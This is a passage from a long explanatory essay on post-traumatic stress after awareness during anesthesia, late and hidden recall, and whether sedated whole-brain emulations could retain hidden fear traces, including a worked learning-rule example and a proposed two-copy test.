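Pandit and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Aceto and colleagues, in which rates of PTSD ranged from 0 to 70% and averaged about 15%. The anesthesiologist George Mashour estimated 13%. *Psychological consequences of awareness and their treatment* gives a higher figure of about a third for severe late psychiatric effects. Aceto and colleagues' review covered medicolegal cases and people who had reported their own awareness, as well as patients identified prospectively. An average of such different studies depends heavily on which ones the reviewers include.

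The best single estimate of the PTSD rate among patients who remember being awake is probably about one in seven, mainly because Whitlock and colleagues found that rate (5 of 35) in the largest group of patients identified soon after surgery. The confidence interval runs from about 5% to 30%. At the usual rate of recall, one in seven would mean one to three cases of PTSD for every 10,000 general anesthetics.

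### Acknowledgment and treatment

Patients don't always tell the hospital that they were awake. In Samuelsson and colleagues' study, 85% had told someone, but only half had told hospital staff. A third of those who told staff or family met skepticism. Forty-one percent said they had lost trust in medical staff, although most regained it.

It seems obvious that doctors should believe these patients, explain what happened and apologize, but whether this prevents PTSD is unknown. Pandit and colleagues describe patients who were calmer after an explanation and others who were angrier about being dismissed than about having been awake. But the UK audit found no overall link between the quality of care after a report and the severity of later harm. This is weak evidence against early support, because most patients in the audit received good care, and staff may have tried hardest with those who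 were already doing worst. Researchers would have to compare different kinds of support among similar patients to settle the question, and with so few cases this would take many hospitals.

Early support may also have lowered some published rates. In one of the trials that Whitlock and colleagues drew on, staff offered expert counseling to every patient who reported memories of the operation. Avidan and colleagues warned in advance that this might reduce psychological harm, and that their results might not apply to patients elsewhere. Most hospitals don't interview every patient, so many people who wake during surgery are never offered counseling.

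For patients who develop PTSD, Pandit and colleagues recommend the treatments that work for other traumas. In exposure-based cognitive behavioral therapy, the patient repeatedly goes over the memory and gradually approaches the things she avoids. In eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, she recalls the event while making guided eye movements. The evidence for both comes mainly from people traumatized by other events, such as assaults or accidents. Both probably help surgical patients too, since the symptoms are similar, but a surgical patient may have to return to the setting where the trauma occurred. *Operating room desensitization as a novel treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder* (2008) reports treating a middle-aged woman by desensitizing her to the operating room. A single case can't show how well this works, since some patients improve without treatment.

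Treatment can also begin while the patient is still on the operating table. If an anesthesiologist suspects that a patient is awake, Pandit and colleagues advise talking to her, explaining what is happening and that someone is dealing with it. They think this is likely to matter more than giving a drug to try to erase the memory. The rat experiments, in which raising the dose after a shock did little to weaken the fear, support this view. Talking is also free and harmless, and an anesthesiologist can do it while deepening the anesthetic.

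### Patients whom these studies could not include

Researchers in these studies counted patients as aware only if they remembered something, so they would have counted someone who woke in terror and then forgot it as not having been aware.

A few patients in the comparison groups may also have been awake during surgery and forgotten it. If 5 to 10% of surgical patients are conscious around the time of intubation, as forearm studies of routine practice suggest, between 9 and 18 of the 184 comparison patients who completed Whitlock and colleagues' checklist might have been awake at some point. Fourteen of the 184 had the full pattern of PTSD symptoms. Nobody knows whether any of the 14 had been awake, because nobody asked them to move a hand during surgery. Illness, pain and intensive care are much more likely to explain most of these cases. But if forgotten awakenings caused some of the symptoms,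 the study would understate the harm of being awake.

Applying the one-in-seven estimate to patients who forget would also be a mistake. As with head injuries, forgetting might protect many of them but leave others with a fear they can't explain. A patient with such a fear would be harder to help because she would have no memory to go over in therapy.

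## Late recall, and distress without recall

Researchers who study PTSD after awareness first have to decide which patients were awake, and they mostly ask the patients. But a patient's answer can change. Some people who remember nothing on the day of surgery give a clear account a week later, and others first mention being awake decades later. There may also be patients who never remember waking but still have nightmares because of it. These groups are hard to tell apart, because someone who has nightmares but no memory today might remember next month.

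### What repeated interviews find

In 2000 Rolf Sandin and colleagues reported on 11,785 patients who had general anesthesia at two Swedish hospitals. They interviewed patients in the recovery area, one to three days after surgery, and again after 7 to 14 days. They found six cases of awareness at the first interview, seven more at the second and another five at the third, according to Pandit and colleagues. If they had stopped after the first interview, they would have missed two-thirds of the 18 cases.

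This is one reason staff in Pittsburgh flagged so few cases. Deis and colleagues explain that staff could flag a case only until they closed the anesthetic record, typically soon after the patient left the recovery area.

Timing can't explain all the low rates, though. Pollard and colleagues asked patients about awareness within 48 hours of surgery and found only one case in about 14,500. Cook and Pandit note in a chapter of the UK audit's report that critics blamed the short follow-up. But Sandin found one case in about 1,960 patients in the first interview alone, more than seven times Pollard's rate. How staff ask, or how they decide what counts as awareness, must matter too.

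Distress can also emerge late, as the two-year follow-up of these Swedish patients showed. Sebel (2004) writes that they reported little distress at first, though *Awareness 1960*, Sandin's own summary, lists mental distress during the episode in 47% of them.

### A national audit of first reports

The UK's Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) instead relied on patients to come forward, as the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP5 Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* (2014) explains. For a year from June 2012, volunteer anesthetists covering every National Health Service hospital sent in new reports from patients who said they had been aware when they expected to be unconscious. The patient had to be telling the health service for the first time, but the operation could have taken place at any time. A group of at least four reviewers assessed each case, and a larger group,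 usually 12 to 16 people, then checked their judgment.

The reviewers accepted 300 reports. They judged 141 to be certain, probable or possible cases of awareness during general anesthesia, or about one in 20,000 anesthetics. Another 70 came from patients whose medical records were unavailable. The rest included drug errors, cases in which doctors had intended only sedation, and accounts that the reviewers thought unlikely.

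| | Certain, probable or possible (141) | No medical records (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before reporting | 52% within a week, 25% after a year or more | Median about 31 years, range about 3 to 62 |
| Distress at the time | 51% | 36% |
| Moderate or severe longer-term harm | 41% | 38% |
| When awareness most often occurred | As anesthesia began (47%) | During the operation itself (53%) |

The last row might reflect changes in anesthetic practice over the decades. It might also reflect changes in patients' memories, so that someone who felt a tube in their throat before surgery remembers, 30 years later, feeling it during surgery.

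Among the 141 stronger cases, patients who reported late were no more or less likely to have been distressed, or to have suffered lasting harm, than those who reported early. Cook and Pandit suggest that patients may stay silent because the experience was too trivial to mention or too traumatic to discuss. If either reason predominated, early and late reporters should differ in how distressing they found the experience, but a mixture of the two could leave no overall difference.

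The comparison of harm is less informative than it looks, because reviewers usually judged harm as it stood when the patient reported. Someone who reported in the recovery room had not had time to develop PTSD, unlike someone who reported ten years later. Some early reporters probably became ill later, and the audit did not record it.

The audit also covers only a small minority of patients who remember being awake. Interviews find about one case in 600 anesthetics, so for every patient in NAP5, more than 30 others may have been willing to tell an interviewer but never told the hospital. These missing patients may have had milder experiences, or they may include the people most afraid of doctors. *Awareness and Dreaming during Anaesthesia*, a Swedish thesis, concludes that researchers can't rely on patients to report awareness without being asked.

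### Why a report comes late

A late report may come from someone who could not retrieve the memory earlier, or from someone who remembered all along but said nothing. It may also be partly or wholly false, built up afterwards from dreams, other people's remarks or repeated questions.

Pandit and colleagues offer a plausible account of late retrieval. A patient who wakes during surgery regains consciousness at least twice, once in the operating room and once in recovery. The second awakening makes more sense to her, so she remembers it better at first, and that memory interferes with her recall of the first. As it fades, the memory of surgery becomes easier to recall. She may also not have known where she was when she woke during surgery. They cite the case of a woman who forgot she was having a cesarean and thought she was being raped, and who recalled the experience only gradually over the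 following months.

Repression is a less plausible explanation, partly because many late memories of surgery are emotionally neutral, as Pandit and colleagues point out.

NAP5 also provides direct evidence of late disclosure. One patient had kept quiet for fear of ridicule and to avoid reliving the event. In 43% of the stronger cases, patients first told an anesthetist other than the one who had treated them, most often while preparing for another operation. Such an appointment gives someone who has always remembered a good reason to speak. The same sights, smells and worries could also bring back a forgotten memory.

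Sometimes a patient remembers part of the surgery but doesn't recognize the memory as such. In Samuelsson's Swedish study of 46 people who had been awake during surgery, eight realized it only later, according to HospiMedica's *No long term psychologic effects of anesthetic awareness*. Someone might remember voices and pressure for months and assume they came from the recovery room, until a relative or a television program suggests otherwise.

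Reconstruction is harder to rule out. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people watched a film of a car crash and were asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. Those who heard "smashed" gave higher speeds and more often remembered broken glass, though the film showed none. Pandit and colleagues argue that spontaneous reports of awareness are unlikely to be false, because patients don't know enough about surgery to invent a convincing account. This argument is persuasive when a patient repeats a surgeon's exact words, but less so when she says only that she heard voices.

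Pandit, in the audit report's chapter on weaker cases, describes an elderly patient who reported hearing conversations during an operation and said the experience had caused a heart attack. But the team had abandoned the operation soon after the anesthetic began, because of an abnormal heart rhythm. BIS had stayed below 40 during the resuscitation, staff denied the conversations, and heart specialists found no heart attack. Another patient remembered the word "magnesium". This was probably a true memory placed at the wrong time, since doctors had treated the patient with magnesium shortly before the anesthetic.

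Dreams probably account for few cases. Across studies, 6% to 50% of patients recalled dreaming around the time of surgery, but the dreams tended to be pleasant and didn't seem related to the depth of anesthesia. NAP5 received only one report in which a patient seemed to have mistaken a vivid dream for awareness.

More often, patients are mistaken about the kind of anesthetic they had. Mashour and colleagues found in 2009 that patients who had not had a general anesthetic reported awareness as often as those who had. Presumably most of those without one really had been awake, as sedated patients often are, and had wrongly thought the doctors meant them to be unconscious.

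Some accounts fit more than one explanation. One elderly patient in NAP5 woke in the recovery area and described voices and some pain. The next day the patient described a knife slicing into skin, and terror at being unable to move. The memory may have become clearer as the drugs wore off, or the patient may have filled in what surgery must feel like. The patient then had flashbacks, which were real under either explanation.

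### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could record the sound in operating rooms and vary how often they interview patients. They might interview one group on days 1, 3 and 14, and another only on day 14. Assessors who didn't know which group each patient was in would then compare the patients' accounts with the recordings.

| What researchers might find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
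| The patient told a relative or wrote about it soon after surgery | Late disclosure |
| The patient said early and privately that she remembered nothing, and later gave details that match the recording | Late retrieval |
| Repeated interviews produce more accounts that match the recordings | Questioning helps people remember or speak |
| Repeated interviews produce more accounts that don't match | Questioning creates false memories |

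A matching detail rules out a wholly invented account, provided nobody has since told the patient about the operation. It can't show whether she remembered the event late or only reported it late. To determine that, researchers need to know what she remembered earlier, and asking her years later is unreliable because people often misjudge how long they have known something.

Without such a study, the most likely answer depends on the delay. Cases reported within days probably include many late retrievals, because patients are still drowsy at the first interview and are asked directly. Reports made decades later are probably mostly late disclosures, since many of these patients had never had a reason to tell anyone. One woman who reported pain and paralysis during a cesarean more than 30 years earlier said she had since put off operations out of fear. She had most likely remembered the reason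 all along. But if the fear came first and the memory much later, she would have suffered for years from an event she couldn't recall.

### Symptoms without a memory

In 1961, long before PTSD was a diagnosis, the psychiatrists Meyer and Blacher reported that patients who had woken paralyzed during heart surgery tended to have repeated nightmares, anxiety, irritability and a preoccupation with death. Sandin's summary presents these symptoms as consequences of awareness, so it doesn't establish that they can occur in someone who never remembers waking.

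In 2012 Michael Wang, Anthony Messina and Ian Russell proposed a classification that allows for this possibility. The Royal College of Anaesthetists reproduces its six grades, in which a conscious patient is one who responds to a command or shows other signs of consciousness:

| Grade | During surgery | Soon after surgery | More than a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unconscious | No recall | No recall |
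| 1 | Conscious | No recall | No recall or emotional effects |
| 2 | Conscious, and hears test words | Implicit memory for the words only | Implicit memory for the words, no emotional effects |
| 3 | Conscious | No recall | PTSD or nightmares, still without explicit recall |
| 4 | Conscious | Explicit recall | Explicit recall, no emotional effects |
| 5 | Conscious | Explicit recall with distress or pain | PTSD or nightmares with explicit recall |

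Grade 3 describes distress without recall, but its inclusion in a classification doesn't show that any patient fits it. Two years later, Pandit and colleagues, including Wang, wrote that it was unknown whether implicit memory after anesthesia harms patients.

The grades also leave out patients who form implicit memories while unconscious, as some of the word experiments suggest can happen, and patients whose recall is delayed. Someone who has nightmares six weeks after surgery and remembers nothing would be in grade 3, but if she recalls the operation in the third month, she belongs in grade 5. A doctor would have to follow a patient for much longer than a month to be confident that she belongs in grade 3.

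NAP5 could not have found such patients even if there were many. Its reviewers used this classification, but they accepted a case only if the patient claimed to have been aware, so anxiety alone didn't qualify. They also excluded several patients who had moved during surgery and later remembered nothing. One, an elderly patient under propofol and isoflurane, sat up mid-operation. The anesthetist deepened the anesthesia, and the patient didn't remember sitting up. Excluding this patient made sense in an audit of what patients report, but researchers looking for distress without recall would need to follow the sleep and mood of patients like this one.

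### What a case report can show

After a hernia operation, a man might sleep badly and wake each night feeling that he can't breathe, without knowing why. Months later, he might remember lying paralyzed with a tube in his throat. A psychiatrist who published the case could reasonably say that the symptoms seemed to come before the memory. If the details were right, the case would also show that doctors should consider surgery as a cause when a patient has unexplained nightmares.

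It doesn't show that the forgotten episode caused the nightmares. Pain, illness and time in the hospital can all disturb sleep, and a person looking for a reason may eventually blame the operation. If his psychiatrist suspected awareness and asked about it repeatedly, the questioning might have produced the memory. The same problem arises with patients who describe a crisis under hypnosis, as Levinson's did. Something similar happened without therapy in a NAP5 case, where a surgical team told a patient that they had been "aware under the anaesthetic". The patient then attributed severe pain felt after waking to awareness during surgery.

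Coincidence alone would also produce some striking cases. The UK has about 2.8 million general anesthetics a year. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 develops nightmares in the following months for reasons unrelated to being awake during surgery, and that one in 20 is briefly conscious during surgery and forgets it. If the two are independent, 2,800,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 gives 140 people a year who would fit grade 3 by chance. The first rate is invented, but even a much lower one would leave enough people for many case reports.

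A single case would be much more convincing if someone had recorded a response to command during the operation, and if the patient had denied any memory of it before the symptoms began. The symptoms should also be specific. Panic at the tune that was playing when the patient squeezed a hand, but not at similar tunes, would be hard to explain by the general stress of a hospital stay. The tester should not know which tune had played. Even then, the case would show only that such harm can happen, and estimating how often it happens would require a comparison group.

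### Following patients who responded

Patients who respond on the isolated forearm test are the obvious people to follow up, because researchers know at the time that they are conscious, and most of them later remember nothing. Patients in the same study who had similar drugs and surgery but did not respond could serve as the comparison group.

The main published results of the forearm studies concern responses and recall. The estimate that 5 to 10% of patients respond in routine practice comes from two of these studies, ConsCIOUS-1 and ConsCIOUS-2, and doesn't show whether responders went on to sleep worse or avoid doctors. A lack of recall among responders is not evidence that they were unharmed, since the question is whether someone can be harmed without recall.

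Even a full psychological follow-up of these patients would probably have been inconclusive. About 34 of the 338 people in ConsCIOUS-2 responded. If 7.6% of surgical patients have the full pattern of PTSD symptoms anyway, as in Whitlock and colleagues' comparison group, two or three of the 34 would have it even if being awake did no harm. If being awake doubled the risk, about five would, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

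To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, researchers would need complete follow-up of about 1,350 patients if one in ten responded, or about 2,500 if one in twenty did. They would need more patients if they studied healthy young adults, whose background rate is probably below 7.6%. A study of that size is feasible, since several awareness trials have been larger. Asking about sleep and avoidance as well as full PTSD would help, because milder symptoms are more common and someone without a memory is unlikely to have ordinary flashbacks.

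Sedation for minor procedures provides some indirect evidence. *The Psychologist* notes that many people who receive midazolam for an unpleasant examination such as an endoscopy remember nothing of it, and believe they were unconscious when they clearly weren't. So many people go through this that doctors would probably have noticed if it often left them with unexplained fears. But an endoscopy patient knows what is happening, can move, and is usually uncomfortable rather than terrified. A paralyzed patient who thinks she is dying may be affected quite differently.

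### Sedation in intensive care

Intensive care is a harsher comparison because patients on a ventilator have a tube in the throat for days. Doctors have traditionally sedated them partly to spare them the experience. If being awake for this were enough to cause lasting harm, patients who received less sedation should do worse.

*Long-term psychological effects of a no-sedation protocol in critically ill patients* (Strøm, Stylsvig and Toft, 2011) followed up a Danish trial of 140 people on ventilators. The researchers had randomly assigned half to receive morphine as needed but no routine sedation. The others received propofol for 48 hours and then midazolam, with a daily pause to let them wake. About two years later, a neuropsychologist interviewed 13 people from each group without knowing which treatment each person had received.

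| Result at about two years | No routine sedation (13) | Sedation with daily pauses (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Score suggesting PTSD, Impact of Event Scale | 1 | 2 |
| Score suggesting PTSD, second questionnaire | 1 | 0 |
| Score suggesting depression | 1 | 4 |
| Remembered being in intensive care | 9 | 8 |
| Remembered nightmares there | 8 | 8 |

PTSD was rare in both groups, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The result is reassuring about leaving patients awake, but it comes from very few people. One case in 13 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 36%. Half of the original 140 had died, and the 26 who took part had been less severely ill than the trial's patients overall, so they may also have been the least affected psychologically.

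These patients were also much better off than someone who wakes during surgery. Each had their own nurse, and the staff could call in another person to comfort anyone in distress. If a patient couldn't tolerate being awake, the staff could sedate them for six hours. The results fit the view that understanding and help protect people, but they don't show what happens to someone who is awake without either.

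The trial also doesn't isolate forgotten distress, since about two-thirds of each group remembered intensive care. In a more relevant earlier study, Kress and colleagues reported that patients whose sedation was interrupted every day had less severe post-traumatic stress than patients under continuous sedation, although none of those who had been woken could remember it. Repeated awakenings that patients forget therefore don't necessarily leave them worse off. But Kress and colleagues assessed only 32 people, and lighter sedation also gets patients off the ventilator sooner, which might improve their mental health regardless of what they remember.

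Strøm and colleagues also cite a study by Jones and colleagues, in which patients who remembered something of intensive care were less prone to PTSD than those who remembered nothing. Forgetting may have contributed to the PTSD, perhaps because people can't make sense of distress they can't recall. But amnesia wasn't assigned at random, so the patients' illness could explain the PTSD instead. Heavily sedated patients are less likely to remember their stay, and they may also have been sicker or more agitated to begin with.

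## Whether a sedated emulation could carry hidden traces

If sedated emulations can carry hidden traces of an experience, the traces should be easier to find than in patients. An operator could in principle read the strength of every connection in a whole-brain emulation and run a second copy that never had the experience. When a patient forgets waking during surgery, nobody can examine the individual connections in her brain to see whether the episode changed them, or find out what she would have been like without it.

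### Virtual painkillers

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports the philosopher Anders Sandberg's proposal that researchers protect emulated animals by giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems altogether. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers," because researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. An opioid acts wherever its receptors are, so it also slows a patient's breathing and makes her drowsy. An operator who knew which simulated signals carried pain could remove only those.

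Both proposals fit the principle of analogy that Sandberg (2014) put forward for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. On this principle, researchers should treat an emulated animal as they would the real one unless they have evidence that the two differ. If it's cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, they should assume it's cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's. Sandberg told Ars Technica that one example of such evidence would be electrical activity in the emulation that looks nothing like the animal's.

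Removing pain wouldn't remove all suffering, as Ars Technica points out. An emulation with no pain signals could still be terrified of being unable to move, as many patients who wake during surgery are.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that emulates a human brain, names the emulation Emma, and puts her through a very long course of training and safety tests. OpenMind might try to protect her by monitoring for brain states associated with pain in humans and keeping her out of them. But Emma would spend much of her training in states that no human brain enters, so the known signs of pain might not apply to her. Disabling her pain center might also make her less able to function. The company also has an incentive to keep Emma from appearing to suffer, which it could do without preventing her suffering.

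Suppose engineers try hundreds of sedation settings and keep whichever one stops an emulation's complaints. A setting that removes the distress would pass, but so would one that only stops the emulation from complaining, or makes it forget before anyone asks. The engineers could choose the wrong one in good faith. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulated minds depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics. One institutional protection would be an outside tester with access to the emulation's internal activity.

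### What current brain models include

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. Both give the same outputs as the brain they model, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail.

The distinction matters here because a hidden trace doesn't show up in what a person reports. Suppose engineers train a model to answer questions as a particular patient would. If she says she remembers nothing of her operation, the model will say the same, but its training doesn't require it to contain the trace that makes her panic at a mask. A faithful emulation of her brain would contain the trace because it would copy the brain that holds it.

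Zanichelli and colleagues also rate models by how much their connections can change. The scale starts with networks whose connections are fixed. Further up, connections change for a short time, or strengthen and weaken depending on when neurons fire. At the top, models also grow new connections and prune old ones. Most models are far from that level, and most leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline that affect whether a brain learns from an event.

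The most complete models so far are of small animals. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a simulated body that could walk, groom itself and feed. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that it needed only four ingredients:

- a map of which neurons connect to which
- the strength of each connection, set by counting synapses
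- a record of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them
- a simple model of how a neuron fires

None of the four changes with experience. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger as "largely missing." The fly's connections would therefore be the same after any experience.

Larger models exist, but they are further from being emulations. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a spiking model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, which shows that simplified simulations on this scale are becoming possible. A model of the cortex alone has no amygdala, so it is poorly suited to studying learned fear.

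Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to a fly model like Eon's. Only 18,674 connections could change, all running from neurons that respond to odors to neurons that influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell. When an odor arrived with dopamine, each of these connections weakened in proportion to how strongly its odor neuron was firing. The model has no sensors for pain, so Asis delivered punishment by directly driving 12 dopamine neurons whose activation works as punishment in living flies.

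After 30 pairings of an odor with punishment, the neurons that promote approach had almost stopped responding to it, falling from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second. Asis measured learning as the change in the gap between "avoid" and "approach" neurons:

| Condition | Change in response, in spikes per second |
|---|---|
| Odor paired with punishment | +11.05 |
| Second odor, presented without punishment | +1.43 |
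| Third odor, never used in training | +0.56 |
| Paired odor, with plasticity switched off | −0.73 |
| Paired odor, with the rule reading the wrong neurons | +0.54 |

The fourth row is the most useful for emulations. The same brain model received the same odor and punishment, but with its connections fixed, it retained essentially nothing.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who chose the learning rule and adjusted parts of the model so that it could tell odors apart. The five runs in each condition used the same simulated brain with different random noise, so their close agreement doesn't show that other brains would behave the same way. Asis didn't sedate the model, and a fly can't report what it remembers. The experiment shows that a whole-brain model can learn a specific aversion once some of its connections can change, which is a necessary step toward a hidden trace.

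### The argument from patients

The possibility of hidden traces in a sedated human emulation is inferred, not observed. Some people and animals keep emotional learning that they can't report. In animals, this learning depends on physical changes in particular circuits. A faithful emulation would reproduce those circuits and the way they change, so it should be able to keep the same kind of learning.

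Each step has a weakness. The best evidence for emotional learning without recall comes from awake people and animals, and Ghoneim and colleagues found no effect when they tried to condition anesthetized people. Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs before it learns as a brain does. An emulated sedative might also behave differently from the drug it imitates, suppressing learning more completely or hardly at all.

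The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks a simulated brain can't feel anything, just as a simulated waterfall isn't wet. Harvard Political Review explains that, on his view, a program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, whatever the symbols stand for. If he's right, no emulation would ever suffer, but one could still carry a hidden trace. Asis's model came to respond differently to a punished odor whether or not it felt anything. Researchers can therefore investigate whether traces form without first settling whether emulations are conscious, although the traces would matter much less if emulations aren't.

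### Six conditions for a hidden trace

For an event during sedation to leave a hidden trace, six things would all have to be true:

| Condition | How it might fail in an emulation | Closest evidence from living brains |
|---|---|---|
| Input arrives | The operator has disconnected the simulated senses | The auditory cortex still responds to sounds in unresponsive people |
| Activity survives the modelled drug | Added inhibition silences the relevant neurons | Hippocampal neurons respond to words under propofol |
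| Plasticity is on | The connections are fixed | Rats learn some fear of a tone at half the isoflurane dose that prevents movement |
| The change persists | It decays within minutes or hours | Word priming mostly fades within a day or so, but shocks can affect young rats into adulthood |
| A later cue engages it | Nothing the emulation meets resembles the event | Some mice fear a box only when they are under the same drug again |
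| Reports miss it | The emulation remembers the event and describes it | A patient with hippocampal damage reacted to a cue but couldn't identify it |

The evidence in the right-hand column comes from different species, drugs and experiments. It shows that each of the six conditions can be met in at least one of these settings, but not that all six can be met together in one sedated brain.

An operator could check most of the conditions separately. Recording the simulated neurons would show whether input arrived and whether activity survived. Comparing connections before and after would show whether they changed, and checking again a simulated week later would show whether the change lasted. Only the last two conditions require testing the emulation's behavior and asking it questions.

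### Imitating a drug

Existing fly models are too simple for an operator to imitate most anesthetics accurately. Their neurons are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which add up inputs as a voltage that gradually leaks away, then fire and reset when the voltage reaches a threshold. An operator could approximate propofol by strengthening inhibition. Ketamine would be harder to imitate because it blocks only one type of excitatory receptor, and the model doesn't distinguish between excitatory receptor types. A model without neuromodulators can't represent dexmedetomidine's main effect.

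Turning a parameter down by a quarter also doesn't necessarily reduce activity or learning by a quarter. When Asis lowered the strength of the signals that reach the odor neurons from 8 times the original value to 6, the model learned about half as much about the first odor (5.1 instead of 11.0 spikes per second) and about a quarter as much about a second odor (2.6 instead of 9.7). Neurons with thresholds can fall silent after a fairly small loss of input. An operator would therefore have to measure how emulated sedation affects activity rather than calculate it from the setting.

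Such thresholds could be protective, since a moderate dose might completely stop learning in some circuits. But the same dose might leave other circuits able to learn. In rats, for example, it takes less isoflurane to prevent learning to fear a place than to prevent learning to fear a tone.

### A worked example

Many models of learning use a rule with three factors. A connection changes when the neuron on each side of it is active and a neuromodulator signals that the moment is important:

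Δw = η × pre × post × M

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, and η is the learning rate, a constant that sets how fast connections change. "Pre" and "post" are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and M is the level of the neuromodulator.

Suppose that all three factors equal 1 when an awake emulation experiences something frightening, and that η is 0.01. Each such event changes the connection by 0.01. Now suppose that sedation reduces the activity of each neuron to 0.3 and the neuromodulator to 0.5. These numbers are invented. Then:

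Δw = 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00045

This is 4.5% of the waking change. The reductions multiply, so sedation that leaves each neuron nearly a third as active as usual removes more than 95% of the learning. But small changes can add up. If 200 events push the same connection in the same direction, the total change is 200 × 0.00045 = 0.09, as much as nine waking events would cause.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

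| Assumption | Change per sedated event, compared with waking | Total after 200 events, in waking events |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 4.5% | 9 |
| Stress raises M to 1.5 despite sedation | 13.5% | 27 |
| Both neurons fire only in bursts, at the same moments | 15% | 30 |
| Deeper sedation reduces all three factors to 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Each change fades by 1% between events | 4.5% | 3.9 |
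| A connection ignores changes below 10% of the waking one | 0% | 0 |

The second row resembles the epinephrine experiments, in which a stress hormone helped some anesthetized rats to learn. The third row is less obvious. Suppose two neurons each fire at their full waking rate 30% of the time, so that their average activity is 0.3 of the waking level. They fire together 9% of the time if their bursts are unrelated but 30% of the time if the bursts coincide, so the connection between them changes more than three times as much when the bursts coincide. Nearby neurons do tend to fire together during parts of a slow wave under propofol. An operator who looked only at average activity could therefore badly underestimate how much a sedated emulation was learning.

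For the row with fading, let δ be the change from each event as a share of the waking change, λ the fraction lost between events, and *n* the number of events. The total just after the last event is:

δ × [1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ] / λ = 0.045 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / 0.01 = 3.9

This total can never exceed δ/λ, or 4.5 waking events, however many events follow. If a tenth of the change faded between events, the limit would be less than half a waking event. Sedation combined with rapid fading might therefore prevent any meaningful trace, even over a very long procedure.

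An emulation could also have a threshold that nobody intended. Computers often save memory by storing numbers in a 16-bit format. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.00098. If a connection has a strength of exactly 1, adding 0.00045 rounds back to 1, so all 200 sedated events would leave its strength unchanged. The waking change of 0.01 would still register. With more precise numbers, the same emulation would accumulate the full 0.09.

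How much a sedated emulation learns also depends on the learning rule. Asis's rule depends on the odor neuron and the dopamine, but not on the receiving neuron. With the same invented reductions, sedation would leave 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of the waking change instead of 4.5%. Asis also included a 1% recovery after each update. Real brains probably follow different rules in different places, so no single percentage could describe how much a sedated emulation learns.

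### Four kinds of sedation

Real drugs combine several effects. Propofol reduces activity, impairs memory and stops the patient from responding, and a doctor can't order one of these without the others. An operator could choose them separately, so two emulations that both look sedated might be in very different conditions:

| What the operator does | Distress at the time | Trace in the connections | Later report |
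|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the signals to the simulated muscles | As likely as when awake | As strong as when awake | A full account, once the signals return |
| Blocks explicit memory | Possible | Emotional learning may remain | Nothing |
| Reduces processing throughout the brain | Less likely as activity falls | Weak or absent | Probably nothing |
| Freezes the connections and leaves activity alone | As likely as when awake | None | Nothing, once the activity dies down |

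An emulation whose muscle signals were cut couldn't complain during the procedure, but it would remember everything, so any later interview should reveal the mistake.

Blocking explicit memory is more dangerous because the emulation could never complain about what happened. An operator might stop the hippocampus from storing new memories or prevent their later recall. In either case, the amygdala might keep learning. This is the most likely way to create a hidden trace, and an operator might do it to spare the emulation a bad memory. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind regularly erases Emma's memory. If the company removed only the memories she could describe, she might still be afraid without knowing why.

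Reducing an emulation's processing comes closest to what anesthesia is meant to do. A deep enough reduction should prevent both distress and learning. But it is hard to know how deep is enough, because the circuits that produce reports might become inactive before the circuits that learn fear.

Freezing an emulation's connections prevents any event from altering them, but it doesn't stop the emulation's activity. If an emulation can suffer at all, it could therefore suffer just as much with its connections frozen. Patients with severe amnesia stayed sad for half an hour after a film they couldn't remember, so a feeling doesn't depend on keeping a lasting record of its cause. An emulation with frozen connections might also stay upset after the event until its activity or simulated hormones settled.

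There may be a limit to how much an operator can freeze. Brains seem to use some very brief changes in their connections to hold information for a few seconds. Freezing these too might disrupt thinking so badly that the model no longer resembled the original brain, which would make it harder to tell what, if anything, the model was experiencing.

### A test with two copies

An operator could look for hidden traces by running two copies of an emulation from the same saved state:

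1. Sedate both copies with identical settings.
2. Play a distinctive tune to both. Give one copy noxious input, such as the signals that a burn would produce, along with the tune. Give the other copy neutral input, such as a light touch, for the same length of time.
3. End the sedation and ask both copies what they remember.
4. Compare the connections in the two copies.
5. Let each copy choose between a room where the tune is playing and a similar room with a different tune.

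If neither copy remembers anything, but only the one that received noxious input avoids the tune, that would be good evidence of a hidden trace. No study of patients can match this comparison, because both copies come from the same brain.

Behavior and connections need separate tests because the size of a change in one may be a poor guide to the size of the change in the other. In Asis's experiment, the model had almost stopped responding to the first odor after training and a pause, yet the plastic connections were on average only 1.5% weaker. An average over all connections would make such a change look trivial. During the pause, which lasted as long as the training, the connections recovered about a quarter of their lost strength, but the learned response shrank by less than 2%.

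A copy that shows no avoidance might still carry a trace. The operator should also test it under sedation again, in case the fear appears only in that state, and check whether it learns a new fear of the tune unusually fast. If the connections differ but no test reveals any effect, the operator still doesn't know whether the difference could ever affect the copy.

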